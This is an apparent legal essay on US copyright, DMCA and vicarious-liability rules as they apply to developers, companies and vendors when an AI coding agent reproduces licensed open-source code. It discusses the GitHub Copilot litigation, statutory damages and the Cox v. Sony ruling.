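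If a user's code is a copy and contains protected expression, the user's ignorance is clearly no defence to direct infringement. Tom (2026), a participant on the mailing list for GHC, a Haskell compiler, is therefore too generous in writing that it is "far from settled" that a user who knows nothing of the code's similarity to the original avoids infringing. It is unsettled how an owner can prove copying when only the model had contact with the original.

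### The reduction for innocent infringers

A copyright owner who wins can choose statutory damages, a sum within a fixed range, instead of proving his losses. The ordinary range is $750 to $30,000 for each work. Under section 504(c)(2), the court may, but need not, reduce the award to as little as $200 for an innocent infringer, who must prove that he did not know, and had no reason to believe, that he was infringing.

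A House of Representatives committee explained in a 1976 report, reprinted in the U.S. Code's *Title 17—Copyrights § 504* (2024), that the reduction was for "occasional or isolated innocent infringement". It was thinking of broadcasters and newspaper publishers, who are especially exposed to such claims. The committee kept a minimum award so that the law would still deter infringement. It also put the burden of proof on infringers, so that they could not escape merely because the copyright owner had failed to disprove their claim of innocence.

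The test-case developer can probably prove that he was unaware of the library. He would find it harder to prove that he had no reason to believe he was infringing, because that depends on what a reasonable person in his position would have thought. The owner would argue that developers know agents sometimes reproduce licensed code, but that general knowledge should not be enough to defeat the plea. Newspaper publishers know that contributors sometimes plagiarise, and the committee still expected the reduction to protect them. But a company that knows about the risk and never checks its code has a weaker case than one whose filter missed the match.

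### Whether the developer had access to the notice

A defendant can lose this reduction in damages under section 401(d), which appears in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Notice, Deposit, and Registration*. If the published copies to which the defendant "had access" carry a proper copyright notice, the court must give no weight to a claim of innocent infringement. A proper notice gives the year of first publication and the owner's name, together with the © symbol, the word "Copyright" or its abbreviation. Most open-source headers meet this description, but a file that only names its licence does not.

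The main appeals court decision on such a bar concerns an identical rule for sound recordings, section 402(d). Whitney Harper downloaded songs through a file-sharing network when she was 16. She said she thought it was like listening to internet radio. The trial judge considered her innocence a question for a jury, and the record companies accepted $200 for each of 37 recordings while keeping their right to appeal. The Fifth Circuit held in *Maverick Recording Co. v. Harper* (Clement, 2010) that Harper could not plead innocence, because the published discs from which the files came had carried copyright notices and her own understanding of copyright was irrelevant. The decision raised the total damages from $7,400 to $27,750.

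The Supreme Court declined to hear Harper's appeal in *Harper v. Maverick Recording Co*, but Justice Alito (2010) objected. He pointed out that the statute refers to notices on phonorecords, which it defines as material objects, and that people who download music generally don't see such a notice. He thought the Fifth Circuit had rejected Harper's plea because she could have found out about the copyright, and had not specified how hard she should have looked. The legal scholar Tonya Evans also argues that a notice alone should not completely bar the plea.

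If the test-case developer's agent opened the library's file during the session, a copy with a notice was available to him, and he would probably lose the reduction even if the agent read only lines 200 to 300. Whether he "had access" is an open question if the model's training was the only contact with the library.

*Maverick* gives the owner a good argument. Harper copied files, but the notices were on the discs, so the notice did not have to be on the thing she copied. The library is also public. But Harper never disputed that she had access to the discs, and her files came with the artist's name and the song's title, so she could have looked for the disc in a shop. The developer received an unlabelled function. Unless his tools had flagged it, he had no title to look up and no particular reason to open that library rather than millions of others.

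This difference makes the narrower meaning of access more convincing. Under the broader meaning, almost anyone with an internet connection would have access to almost every public file, and the reduction would rarely help anyone who copied from a project with proper notices. A court that followed *Maverick* closely might still disagree. For one library, the choice between the two meanings changes the minimum award by only $550, so it will matter most in a case involving hundreds of libraries.

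### Carelessness, recklessness and wilful blindness

If the copyright owner proves that the infringement was wilful, the award can rise to $150,000 for each work. Under the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *17.39 Copyright—Damages—Willful Infringement*, infringement is wilful if the defendant knew he was infringing, recklessly disregarded the owner's rights, or was wilfully blind to them.

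The U.S. Supreme Court defined wilful blindness in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case about deep fryers. Pentalpha, an appliance maker in Hong Kong, bought a fryer made by the French company SEB and copied everything except its cosmetic features. It chose a model that was made for sale outside the United States and carried no American patent markings. Then it hired a lawyer to check for patents without telling him whose design it had copied, and he found none that Pentalpha's fryer infringed.

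The court held that a person is wilfully blind if he believes there is a high probability that a fact exists and deliberately acts to avoid learning it. A jury could find both the belief and the avoidance from Pentalpha's choices. A reckless person knows of a substantial and unjustified risk but need not have tried to avoid the truth. A negligent person should have known of the risk but did not.

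*Erickson v. Kast* (2019) shows how this distinction affects damages. Kraig Kast hired a firm to redesign his company's website, and the firm used three of Jim Erickson's photographs without a licence. The trial judge told the jury that Kast had acted wilfully if he "should have known" of the infringement, and the jury awarded $450,000. The Ninth Circuit set aside the finding of wilfulness, because "should have known" describes carelessness. Without wilfulness, Erickson could have received at most $90,000 in statutory damages.

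### Three developers with the same 48 lines

Suppose that three developers ship the function from the test case, and that 18 of the matching lines are protected. All three infringe.

One of them had no warning. His session log contained no trace of the library, the output carried no notice, and his tools flagged nothing. He has a good case for the $200 minimum if section 401(d) does not bar it. If he skipped a check that careful companies normally run, a judge might find that he had reason to believe he was infringing. He would then lose the reduced minimum, but his carelessness would not make the infringement wilful.

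Another developer accepted a function despite a match report from his tool that named the matching library and its GPLv2 licence. If he read the report and shipped the code anyway, he was at least reckless, unless he had a good reason to think the code was free to use. Under the Ninth Circuit's commentary, carrying on after a warning is not wilful if the defendant believes reasonably and in good faith that he is not infringing. He could reasonably believe that a few matching calls to a standard library were routine, but not 18 lines with another programmer's unusual names and comments. If he had received hundreds of reports and never opened this one, the copyright owner would need evidence that he knew what such reports usually contained.

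The third developer deliberately switched off his filter to avoid learning about matches, but wilful blindness also requires a belief that copying was highly probable. GitHub reports matches in less than 1% of suggestions, so he could truthfully say that he expected any given function to be original. The copyright owner would instead point to the whole product. If one suggestion in 200 matches public code and matches occur independently, a developer who accepts 600 suggestions has about a 95% chance of accepting at least one match. A match does not necessarily infringe copyright, and it is unclear whether a general belief that something in the product was copied would satisfy the test for these 48 lines.

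The owner may not have to settle that point, because recklessness is enough for the higher award. A message from the developer such as "turn it off, I'd rather not know" would be strong evidence of recklessness. But switching off a filter because it kept blocking harmless code might only be careless, or even reasonable if the company scanned the finished product.

Prosecutors can also bring criminal charges for wilful infringement, for example when it is done for commercial gain. Under section 506, evidence of copying or distribution alone cannot prove that the infringement was wilful, and most courts require an intention to break the law. The developer who had no warning therefore commits no crime. Prosecutors are very unlikely to charge the other two over 18 lines, though the developer who read the match report would find it harder to deny acting wilfully.

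### Statutory damages for the 60-line function

The court makes one award for each work, so the range is the same whether the company ships the 18 protected lines to one customer or 50,000. According to the notes to the U.S. Code, having several copyright owners doesn't multiply the award either, which matters for a library with hundreds of contributors. A company that copies from several independent libraries faces a separate award for each.

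| Court's finding | One library | Three libraries |
|---|---|---|
| Innocent, with the full reduction | $200 | $600 |
| Neither innocent nor wilful | $750 to $30,000 | $2,250 to $90,000 |
| Wilful, at the maximum | $150,000 | $450,000 |

The court awards whatever sum within the range it considers just. It would probably choose one near the bottom if a developer had carelessly copied eighteen lines and quickly replaced them.

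Many open-source authors cannot claim any of these sums. Section 412 bars statutory damages and legal fees for published work if the infringement began before the author registered the copyright, unless he registered within three months of first publication. Suppose the library came out in January 2025 and the agent wrote the 48 lines into the company's product in June 2026. The author could claim both if he had registered in May 2026. If he registered in August 2026, after finding the copy, he could still sue but could claim neither. Foreign authors can generally sue in the United States without registering, but section 412 still applies to them.

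Open-source authors rarely register their code, so they typically cannot get statutory damages, which the developer's innocence could otherwise reduce or his wilfulness increase. They also cannot recover their legal fees in such a case, which may matter more to them, since a lawsuit can easily cost more than a few copied lines are worth.

### Actual losses, profits and orders to stop

An author who did not register in time can still recover his actual losses and the infringer's profits from the copied code, and the infringer's innocence does not reduce either. If the library's author sells commercial licences for $4,000, that fee is a reasonable measure of his loss. If he offers the library only under the GPL, his financial loss may be small and hard to prove.

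To recover profits, the author has to prove the company's gross revenue, and the company has to prove its costs and how much of the profit came from other sources. Suppose the product brought in $2 million and cost $1.5 million. If the court attributed 1% of the remaining $500,000 to the copied scoring scheme, the author would receive $5,000 in profits, plus compensation for any loss the $5,000 did not already cover. State of mind can make a small difference, because the Ninth Circuit has let non-wilful infringers deduct the income tax they paid on the profits. At the federal corporate rate of 21%, that would reduce the $5,000 to $3,950.

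Someone who copies unknowingly can still owe a lot of money if the copied part accounts for much of a product's appeal. Owen later attributed about $1.6 million of the earnings from "My Sweet Lord" to the tune of "He's So Fine", but he limited what Harrison had to pay because Harrison's former manager had bought the rights to the older song during the dispute.

A court can also order the company to stop, even if the company did not know where the code came from. Even Hand, who would have spared the magazine from damages, agreed that a court could stop an innocent publisher once the publisher learned that it had published a copy. He would also have made the magazine give up its profits, because keeping them would enrich it unfairly at the author's expense.

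The owner's ignorance can give him more time to sue. He has three years after his claim arises, but many courts start counting only when he discovers the infringement or should have discovered it. The company sells its product without source code, so the owner of the 48 lines might reasonably take years to find them there.

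## Missing copyright notices and the GitHub Copilot case

Open-source authors who have not registered their code can sometimes sue over a missing notice instead. Section 1202(b) of the Copyright Act, which Congress added in 1998 as part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), forbids removing or altering copyright management information, such as the author's name, copyright notice and licence terms attached to a work. Most courts let authors sue under this section without registering first, and statutory damages run from $2,500 to $25,000 per violation.

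Ignorance is a defence to a claim under section 1202(b), though not to infringement itself. A developer violates that section only if they knew a copyright notice had been removed or removed it on purpose.

### What the owner has to prove about knowledge

The copyright owner must prove that a defendant who stripped a notice did so intentionally. If the defendant distributed a copy that someone else had stripped, the owner must prove that the defendant knew the notice had been removed without the owner's permission. In both cases, the owner must also prove that the defendant knew, or had reasonable grounds to know, that the removal would "induce, enable, facilitate, or conceal" an infringement, in the words of the statute quoted by the law firm Finnegan.

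Carelessness can satisfy only section 1202(b)'s requirement about consequences, so a developer who should have noticed a missing header but didn't has not violated the section. A developer who suspected the removal and deliberately avoided checking is at greater risk, because courts treat wilful blindness as knowledge. The burden of proof also helps the developer, because under section 1202(b) the owner must prove that the developer knew, whereas a developer seeking the $200 award for innocent infringement must prove his own innocence.

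The requirement about consequences can defeat a claim by itself. In *Stevens v. CoreLogic* (2018), two photographers sued a company whose property-listing software dropped the metadata from their pictures of houses. The Ninth Circuit ruled for the company because the photographers had no evidence that removing the metadata had helped anyone infringe or was likely to, and the mere possibility of future infringement was not enough.

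However, the infringement can be the defendant's own. In *Mango v. BuzzFeed* (2020), a BuzzFeed journalist published a news photograph and credited it to a law firm instead of the photographer. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, held that concealing BuzzFeed's own infringement satisfied the section. A company that knowingly strips a library's GPL header to hide its use in a closed-source product could be liable for the same reason.

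### The 2022 complaint and Judge Tigar's rulings

In November 2022, anonymous programmers who had published code on GitHub under open-source licences sued GitHub, its owner Microsoft, and OpenAI in a federal court in California. They said that Copilot and Codex, the OpenAI model that powered it, had been trained on their code and sometimes reproduced it without the names, notices and licence terms. At the time, Copilot suggested code as a programmer typed and was not an agent that opened files and copied from them.

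The complaint put the minimum damages at $9 billion. It assumed that each of Copilot's 1.2 million users had received one offending output, and it counted three violations of section 1202 per output, at $2,500 each. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Faces Early Appeal in First AI Copyright Suit From Coders* points out that the programmers did not claim copyright infringement. They probably wanted to avoid having to register their code and argue about fair use.

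Judge Jon Tigar dismissed most of the claims in May 2023, including those for fraud, negligence and providing false copyright information. According to Knowing Machines' *Doe 1 v. GitHub*, he let the claims proceed that the companies had removed copyright notices, distributed code without them, and broken the open-source licences. He also accepted that the removal could have been intentional. A mailing-list post, *Github Copilot Litigation*, quotes the allegations he relied on, which were that Copilot had once reproduced some copyright information and that the companies had altered Copilot to stop it from doing so.

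In January 2024, Tigar held that federal copyright law displaced the remaining state-law claims except breach of contract (Sookman, 2024, *Generative AI litigation*). He also dismissed the section 1202(b) claim because the complaint had no example of Copilot producing an identical copy of the programmers' code, but he gave them one more chance to find one.

The plaintiffs returned with two new arguments. First, they argued that Copilot's filter for suggestions matching public code proved that the tool could reproduce code word for word. Second, they cited a study by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, which found that models memorise more when they are larger, when text is repeated in the training data, and when prompts are longer.

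Tigar rejected both arguments in the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part Denying in Part Motions to Dismiss* (2024), and this time he dismissed the claim for good. He reasoned that the filter did not make Copilot more likely to reproduce these programmers' work, and that the matches might be short, common functions. The study had not tested their code, and it had found that Copilot "rarely emits memorized code in benign situations" and mostly did so when the prompt contained long excerpts very similar to the training data. That was a good answer for a tool that completed lines in 2022, but it would be less reassuring about an agent with thousands of lines of a well-known project in its context.

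Section 1202(b) does not contain the word "identical". Tigar took the requirement that copies be identical from earlier decisions by courts in the western states, but a federal judge in Texas had rejected it in 2023. Applied strictly, the requirement would let a copyist avoid liability by renaming one variable. The agent in the test case added 12 lines of its own to the 48 that match the library, which might be enough to avoid liability. In September 2024, Tigar let the programmers appeal before the rest of the case was finished, because trial judges disagreed on whether copies must be identical.

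### What the Ninth Circuit decided

At the February 2026 hearing, the companies wanted more than a ruling on identical copies. OpenAI's lawyer, Lisa Blatt, asked the judges to distinguish a defendant who tampers with a notice on an existing work from one who leaves notices off its own products. GitHub's lawyer, Chris Cariello, said the programmers had to explain how the removal happened, because "Stripping is an act". When a judge asked where the statute draws the line on copying, the programmers' lawyer, Jesse Panuccio, said courts had long been deciding whether someone had copied enough of a work to matter. Courthouse News' *AI companies urge Ninth Circuit to make copyright decisions clear* reports these exchanges.

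On September 16, 2026, Judge Miller (2026) upheld the dismissal of *Doe v. GitHub* for a unanimous panel. He first found that the programmers had standing, the right to sue in federal court. Standing requires an actual injury or a real risk of one, and the programmers had plausibly alleged a substantial risk that Copilot would reproduce their code without attribution.

The programmers lost because the statute forbids people to "remove or alter" copyright information. By their own account, Copilot produced the statistically most likely completion given its training data. Miller reasoned that it was therefore creating new works that had never contained the notices, so there was nothing to remove. In their complaint, the programmers included examples they called "essentially verbatim", but close copying was not enough without an act of removal.

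Unlike under Tigar's test, a plaintiff now has to allege facts showing that someone removed the information from a copy of an existing work. *Doe v. Github* (2026), an article by CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, says the court recognised that similarity between two works can still be circumstantial evidence of removal. For example, if a product contains a library's file with every comment in place, including the misspelt ones, and only the author's name and licence are missing, it would be reasonable to infer that somebody deleted them.

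The programmers had another theory, that the companies removed information from existing works if they deleted the notices from their collected copies of the code before training the model on them. The programmers' opening brief, *Doe 1 Appellant Brief April 9 2025* (2025), alleged intentional removal in its account of the facts, but the court held that they had forfeited this theory. Law360's *9th Circ. Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Win Over Source Code Suit* explains that they had not given enough notice that they wanted to pursue it. Forfeiture binds only these programmers, so another author could still raise the theory.

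### How far the ruling goes

CCIA's headline that the Ninth Circuit "saves AI training" overstates the ruling. The court did not decide whether training on public code is fair use, although CCIA's brief had argued that it is. It also did not decide whether Copilot's output infringes copyright, because the programmers had never said that it did. It did not rule on the two contract claims, one over the open-source licences and one accusing GitHub of selling licensed material. CCIA acknowledges in the article that AI-generated code can still lead to liability under copyright law or the DMCA.

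The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, also supported the companies. EFF (2025) had argued that section 1202 covers information removed from existing works, not information that is missing from a new one. Mullin (2026), in *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*, called the decision a win for internet users and programmers, although the plaintiffs were themselves programmers. The Authors Guild and three publishers' associations had supported the plaintiffs, according to the list of briefs in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Doe 1 v. Github*.

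The court's reading fits the statute's wording better. Congress wrote "remove or alter", and it could have written "omit" if it had wanted to require credit on every copy. The programmers are right that an author loses the same credit whether a program deletes the name from a copy or produces a copy without it. Authors whose code Copilot reproduces can still sue for infringement, although they would have to register their copyright and answer a fair use defence.

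One day after the Ninth Circuit's ruling in *Doe v. GitHub*, Anthropic cited it in another case, against music publishers who had brought a DMCA claim over song lyrics, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic tells Judge Lee the Ninth Circuit's Doe v. GitHub ruling supports* (2026). The hearing on both sides' motions was set for October 21.

The programmers' normal deadline for requesting a rehearing was September 30, and nobody seems to have reported a petition. If they did not file one, they have until December 15 to ask the Supreme Court to take the case, unless the Court extends that deadline.

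### *Raw Story v. OpenAI*

The main theory in *Raw Story v. OpenAI* is the one the programmers forfeited. The news sites Raw Story and AlterNet sued in New York in February 2024, alleging that OpenAI had stripped authors' names and copyright notices from their articles before training ChatGPT on them.

That November, Judge Colleen McMahon dismissed the case because she found no injury that would give the sites standing. They had not shown that ChatGPT had given anyone a copy of one of their articles without its notice, and she thought ChatGPT was unlikely to do so, given how much text it had trained on. In her view, their real complaint was that OpenAI had used the articles without paying, which section 1202(b) does not address. Another judge in the same court, Jed Rakoff, let a similar claim by the news site The Intercept go ahead. The Second Circuit scheduled argument in Raw Story's appeal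 for March 18, 2026, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World.

The programmers had examples of Copilot reproducing their code, which helped to show a risk of injury, but their case failed because they did not describe a removal in that output. The news sites did describe a removal, but their case failed because they could not point to a reader who had received the result. An author with evidence of both the removal and a reader who received the result would have a much better case. Someone outside an AI company will struggle to get evidence of the removal, because it happens inside the company's systems.

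### An agent that leaves out the header

A coding agent can leave that evidence on the developer's own computer. Suppose the session log in the test case shows that the agent opened the library's file at line 1, with its GPLv2 header, and then wrote the function into the company's code without the header. The owner could then identify a copy that had the notice and the step at which it was lost, so Cariello's objection to the Copilot complaint would not work.

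The company could reply that the agent removed nothing, because the library's file still has its header and the function never had one of its own. *Murphy v. Millennium Radio* (2011) suggests otherwise. A radio station employee scanned a photograph from a magazine and posted it online, leaving out the photographer's credit printed beside it. The Third Circuit let the photographer's claim proceed even though the magazine was still intact, as the library's file is. The main dispute in *Murphy* was whether a printed credit counted as copyright management information, so a court could still decide that a new file containing one borrowed function is a new work in Miller's sense.

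Whether the agent removed the header would depend on the details of the session. If the agent opened only lines 200 to 300, the header never entered its context, and it is harder to say that the agent removed it. If the agent copied the whole file into the project and then deleted the header, it is hard to deny that it did.

The owner still has to prove what the developer knew. The developer in the test case never saw the header, so he did not remove it intentionally. He did not know anything was missing when the company shipped the product. Unless the law treats the agent's actions or knowledge as his or the company's, the claim fails, even if he could have found the header by searching the log for a minute.

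He would lose this defence if he had watched the agent open the file and noticed the header, because he would then know that the function had arrived without it. Since the company distributes the product without source code, he would also have good reason to know that the omission would help to hide an infringement. Telling the agent to leave out all comments and author names could damage his defence just as much. He would not know whose notices the agent would drop, but a court could fairly find that he intended to remove any it came across.

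Some companies run a tool that adds their own copyright notice to every source file. If a file contained copied lines, the notice would wrongly name the company as their copyright owner. Section 1202(a) forbids false copyright management information only when someone provides it knowingly and intends to assist or conceal infringement, so a company that knew nothing about the copying would have a defence to that claim too.

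The missing information can be less formal than a header. Programmers often credit borrowed code with a comment that links to the source. The Fifth Circuit (2026) held in August that a web address can be copyright management information if it clearly conveys the kind of details the statute lists. A link to a GitHub project usually contains the owner's account name and the project's name, so an agent that copies a function but leaves out the comment with the link might be removing protected information.

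Suppose the model wrote the 48 lines from memory, a match report then gives the developer the library's name and licence, and he ships the function anyway. He knows whose notice is missing, but under *Doe v. GitHub* he probably has not violated section 1202(b), because nobody removed the notice from an existing copy. The owner would have to sue him for infringement instead, and the match report would be good evidence that he infringed wilfully.

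## Who is liable when an agent copies

Software is not a legal person, so a coding agent can't own anything or be sued for damages. The owner of the 48 matching lines has to sue the developer, his employer or the vendor that runs the model. If the agent's output includes the sentence "I wrote this from scratch", that is evidence about where the code came from and what the developer had reason to believe, but it doesn't shift anyone's responsibility to the agent.

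### Volitional conduct

An owner who sues for direct infringement must show that the defendant did the copying. When a machine made the copy, American courts look for volitional conduct, meaning an act of the defendant's own that directly caused the copy, whether or not the defendant meant to infringe. In *Perfect 10 v. Giganews* (2017), the Ninth Circuit treated this requirement as ordinary causation. Giganews ran servers for Usenet, a network of discussion groups, and subscribers posted Perfect 10's photographs there. Giganews did not directly infringe, because its servers automatically stored and passed on whatever subscribers posted.

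The test comes from *Religious Technology Center v. Netcom* (1995), in which a federal judge in California refused to hold an internet provider directly liable after its computer automatically copied a text that a customer had posted. The best-known application is the Second Circuit's *The Cartoon Network LP, LLLP v. CSC Holdings, Inc.* (2008). The cable company Cablevision planned to let customers record television programmes on hard disks at its premises. A customer would choose a programme with the remote control, and Cablevision's computers would copy it. The court held that the customer made the copy, as the user of a home video recorder does.

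Walker distinguished between a customer who asks a copy-shop employee to run the copier and one who instructs a system that "automatically obeys commands". He also thought Cablevision had less control over these recordings than over its video-on-demand service, where it chose the individual programmes.

With autocomplete, the developer presses a key to accept lines he can see, so he plainly causes the copy in his file. The vendor's system makes an earlier copy to display the suggestion, which disappears if the developer keeps typing, and that copy may be too brief to count as one in law. Cablevision's system held each fragment of a programme in temporary memory for at most 1.2 seconds, and Walker ruled that this was too short to count.

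A chat request is harder to classify. Cablevision's customer picked a particular programme, whereas a developer who asks for a download function describes a task, and the vendor's system supplies the wording. This makes the vendor look more like a video-on-demand company. Disney and other film studios sued MiniMax, whose Hailuo service generates pictures and videos, alleging that the results contained details of their characters "beyond what was specified in the prompt", according to Loeb & Loeb's *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Disney’s Copyright Suit Against Chinese AI Developer Advances* (2026) reported that a federal judge in California let both the direct and the secondary claims proceed in May 2026. The judge decided only that the allegations were plausible. Even if a chat vendor infringes directly, a developer who pastes the answer into his project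 makes another copy himself.

If the agent works overnight, the developer doesn't even paste the code himself. Suppose he assigns a task at six in the evening, the agent writes the 48 lines at two in the morning, and an automatic process accepts them once the tests pass. He could say he pressed no button to make this copy. *ABKCO v. Sagan* (2022) gives him some support. The Second Circuit cleared William Sagan, who ran a business selling recordings of old concerts, of direct infringement because he had not pressed the button himself. Meyer (2025) objects that this test could shrink the range of volitional conduct "to an absurd degree".

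The overnight developer's argument should still fail. Cablevision's customers could also order a recording in advance and go to bed, and the court still treated them as the ones who made the copies. Netcom only ran a machine that other people used, whereas the test-case company started the agent for its own purposes, let it write files and kept the result. It should not matter that the developer did not choose the library, because the hotel in *Jewell-LaSalle* was held to have performed songs it did not choose.

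### Making a copy and distributing it

The owner has a separate right to control distribution. A company that ships the product distributes the 48 lines, no matter who or what generated them, and it is usually clear who decided to ship. The company could therefore be liable even if a court held that only the vendor had made the first copy.

Volition matters more when a company runs the code on its own servers, for example behind a website. Its customers never receive a copy, so the copyright owner has to rely mainly on the right to control copying. But the company's staff make further copies when they install the program on those servers, so a volition argument about the agent's first copy may not protect the company.

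### Employers and contractors

An employer is liable for infringement that employees commit as part of their jobs. Writing code is the developer's job, so the company is responsible for the 48 lines even if no manager knew he used an agent. The developer is also personally liable, although a copyright owner will usually prefer to sue the party with more money.

A company can also be liable for a contractor's infringement. Vicarious liability applies to a defendant who had the right and ability to supervise the infringing conduct and a direct financial interest in it, even if the defendant didn't know about the infringement.

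The facts of the Ninth Circuit's *Rearden, LLC v. Walt Disney Pictures* (2025) resemble a case in which nobody read the agent's session log. Disney hired DD3 for visual effects on its 2017 film *Beauty and the Beast*. DD3 captured the actors' faces with MOVA, a program that Rearden owned and DD3 had no right to use. DD3 had assured Disney that it had all the necessary rights, and Rearden did not complain to Disney until after the film's release. A jury found Disney vicariously liable and awarded $250,638 in damages. Judge Tigar, who also heard the Copilot case, overturned the verdict because he thought Disney had no practical way to identify the infringement.

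The appeals court reversed the trial judge. Disney's contract let it review DD3's work and end the arrangement over infringement, and two Disney representatives attended every capture session. According to Rearden's evidence, a Rearden copyright notice appeared on computers on the set whenever someone loaded a new file. Both representatives testified that they never saw it. The court said that the jury could disbelieve them, and that they could have seen the notice if they had used Disney's right to review the work. Rearden's claim for contributory infringement had failed before trial because Rearden had no evidence that Disney knew of the infringement.

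A software company that hires a freelancer is in a similar position if its contract lets it inspect his work. A licence header in his agent's log is like the notice on the set. But DD3's fee was $31 million, almost half the film's effects budget, and other studios had checked the rights to MOVA with Rearden's founder. A jury might not expect a company to investigate one function so thoroughly. The court also left open whether an owner must always prove that the defendant could have identified the infringement.

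The law firm Manatt asks in *Ninth Circuit Strikes Cautionary Note for Studios in the AI Age* (2025) whether studios could face the same liability for using AI platforms that turn out to infringe. That would extend the liability considerably, because Disney could watch DD3 work and tell it to stop, while an ordinary customer cannot inspect or halt a vendor's training.

An owner could try to hold the vendor vicariously liable for its customers' infringement. The vendor can suspend accounts and filter output, so it has some control, but the owner must also prove that the vendor profits directly from the infringement. In *Cox v. Sony*, a case about an internet provider, the Fourth Circuit held in 2024 that a flat monthly fee was not enough, because Cox would have earned the same if every subscriber had stopped infringing. The Supreme Court declined to review that ruling. A vendor that charges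 by the amount of text earns money from the 48 copied lines, but it would earn the same from 48 original ones.

### Contributory liability after *Cox v. Sony*

For more than 50 years, federal appeals courts also held people liable if they knew of someone else's infringement and materially contributed to it. The Supreme Court abandoned that rule in March 2026 in *Cox v. Sony*. Cox had received more than 163,000 notices about subscribers sharing music illegally. *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (Ochoa, 2026) recounts that over two years Cox closed only 32 accounts for repeat infringement, but hundreds of thousands for unpaid bills. A jury had awarded the record companies $1 billion.

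All nine justices ruled for Cox. Justice Thomas, writing for seven of them, held that a provider is liable only if it intended customers to use its service to infringe. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026), an owner can prove this intent in only two ways:

- The provider induced the infringement, for example by advertising its service as a tool for infringing.
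- The provider tailored the service to infringement, so that it has no substantial lawful use.

Continuing to serve customers while knowing that some will infringe is not enough for liability. Justice Sotomayor agreed that Cox should win but objected to limiting the doctrine to these two forms. She pointed out that in other areas of law, a person who acts while substantially certain of a result can count as intending it. Cotropia and Gibson (2026), in *Getting Online Copyright Right*, likewise complain that the majority "mangles the ordinary meaning" of intent. Ochoa adds that the court treated a service like a product. The maker of a video recorder has no further dealings with its buyers, but a service provider can learn which customers are infringing and stop serving them.

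A copyright owner who sues a vendor over what its customers ship will struggle, because a coding agent has obvious lawful uses and vendors do not usually advertise it as a way to copy GPL code. In the litigation against OpenAI, the *New York Times* and the *Daily News* gave up claims that OpenAI and Microsoft had materially contributed to users' infringement. The judge then refused to let them add new theories of contributory infringement against Microsoft, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim* (2026). The site's *Cox Communications decision continues to wipe out contributory infringement claims* (2026) predicts that most such claims against AI companies will end the same way.

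Some claims have survived. The MiniMax judge found inducement plausible because the company had advertised Hailuo with images of the studios' characters. Midjourney faces similar claims from Disney and Warner, and argued in August that it had never clearly encouraged infringement, according to MLex's *Midjourney replies, supports of judgment vs. Disney, Warner US copyright claims* (2026). Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* (2026) describes *Nazemian v. NVIDIA*, in which authors alleged that NVIDIA gave customers scripts whose only purpose was to download and prepare a data set containing pirated books. Judge Tigar considered the scripts separately from the much larger toolkit that contained them, and found it plausible that they had no lawful use. A copyright owner could similarly base a claim on one feature of a coding agent, such as a command that deletes licence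 headers.

In *Grecco v. Twitter*, a photographer's claims survived because he alleged that Twitter had ignored more than 100 specific notices. That ruling is harder to reconcile with *Cox*, in which the Supreme Court held that merely failing to act on notices does not prove intent. The *Grecco* judge stressed that Cox had at least tried to discourage infringement. GitHub's *Developer policy update* (2026) describes *Cox* as requiring evidence of "intent to encourage or materially contribute to infringement", but the Supreme Court dropped material contribution as a separate route to liability.

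Under *Cox*, a defence based on state of mind helps vendors far more than users. A vendor that knows in general that some customers will ship licensed code by accident is not liable for their infringement, but a customer who ships the code is liable even if he did not know where it came from. The vendor can still be sued for infringing directly, by training on the library or by generating the output, and ignorance is no defence to those claims.

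### Whether the user knows what the agent read

Suppose the log shows that the agent opened the library's licence file, which contains the GPL, then opened the library's source and wrote the function. The developer never looked at the log. His liability for infringement doesn't depend on what he knew, but wilfulness and the claim for a missing notice under section 1202(b) do.

If a junior programmer had read the licence, agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others, would probably settle whether the company knew about it. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary that American judges often follow, a principal is treated as knowing whatever its agent knows or has reason to know, if the fact matters to the agent's work. The company would therefore be treated as knowing about the GPL even if the programmer told nobody. This rule, called imputation, prevents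 a company from staying ignorant by leaving all the reading to its staff. The main exception is for an agent working against the principal, such as an embezzler.

A coding agent is not an agent in the legal sense, because the *Restatement* requires an agent to be a person. Its commentary treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. On this view, the coding agent's log is an unread document on the company's own computer. It is evidence of what the developer could have found out, which weakens his claim to be an innocent infringer, but it does not prove that he knew.

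*The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) proposes factors for deciding when the law should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional, without making the system a legal person. The law firm Jones Walker says the paper separates legal status from attribution, which means assigning conduct and intent to somebody. Contract law already allows some attribution. Under a Connecticut statute, electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual was aware of what they did. But a rule can hold a company to its software's contracts without treating the company as knowing every fact in the software's files.

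Imputing to a developer everything his coding agent read would go too far. An agent may open thousands of files in a night, and a licence in its context may have had no effect on what it wrote. A human employee can recognise that a licence matters and warn someone. The Ninth Circuit's approach in *Rearden* makes more sense, because the court held Disney responsible for a notice it could have seen, without pretending that it had seen it. If the agent's closing summary listed a GPL library as the function's source, the developer received a warning, and the copyright owner could reasonably argue that he was reckless not to read it. He would face the same legal risk if he was wilfully blind to what the log contained.

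### Two proposals for AI liability

Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* that because many laws depend on intention and AI programs have none, a company could escape those laws by replacing employees with software. They propose that using an AI agent in place of a human one should not lower anyone's duty of care. Where a law requires knowledge, recklessness or purpose from a person, they would hold those who design and use AI to a standard of reasonableness. They would leave strict liability unchanged.

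They argue that subjective standards exist partly to protect human freedom, since people who fear punishment for honest mistakes may avoid lawful speech or action, and that software has no such freedom to protect. This is persuasive about the software but less so about its users, who might avoid a useful tool if every unread log could count against them. Their standard could make the developer liable under section 1202(b) because he should have checked the log. The statute requires actual knowledge that a notice is missing, so Congress would probably have to amend it to adopt their standard.

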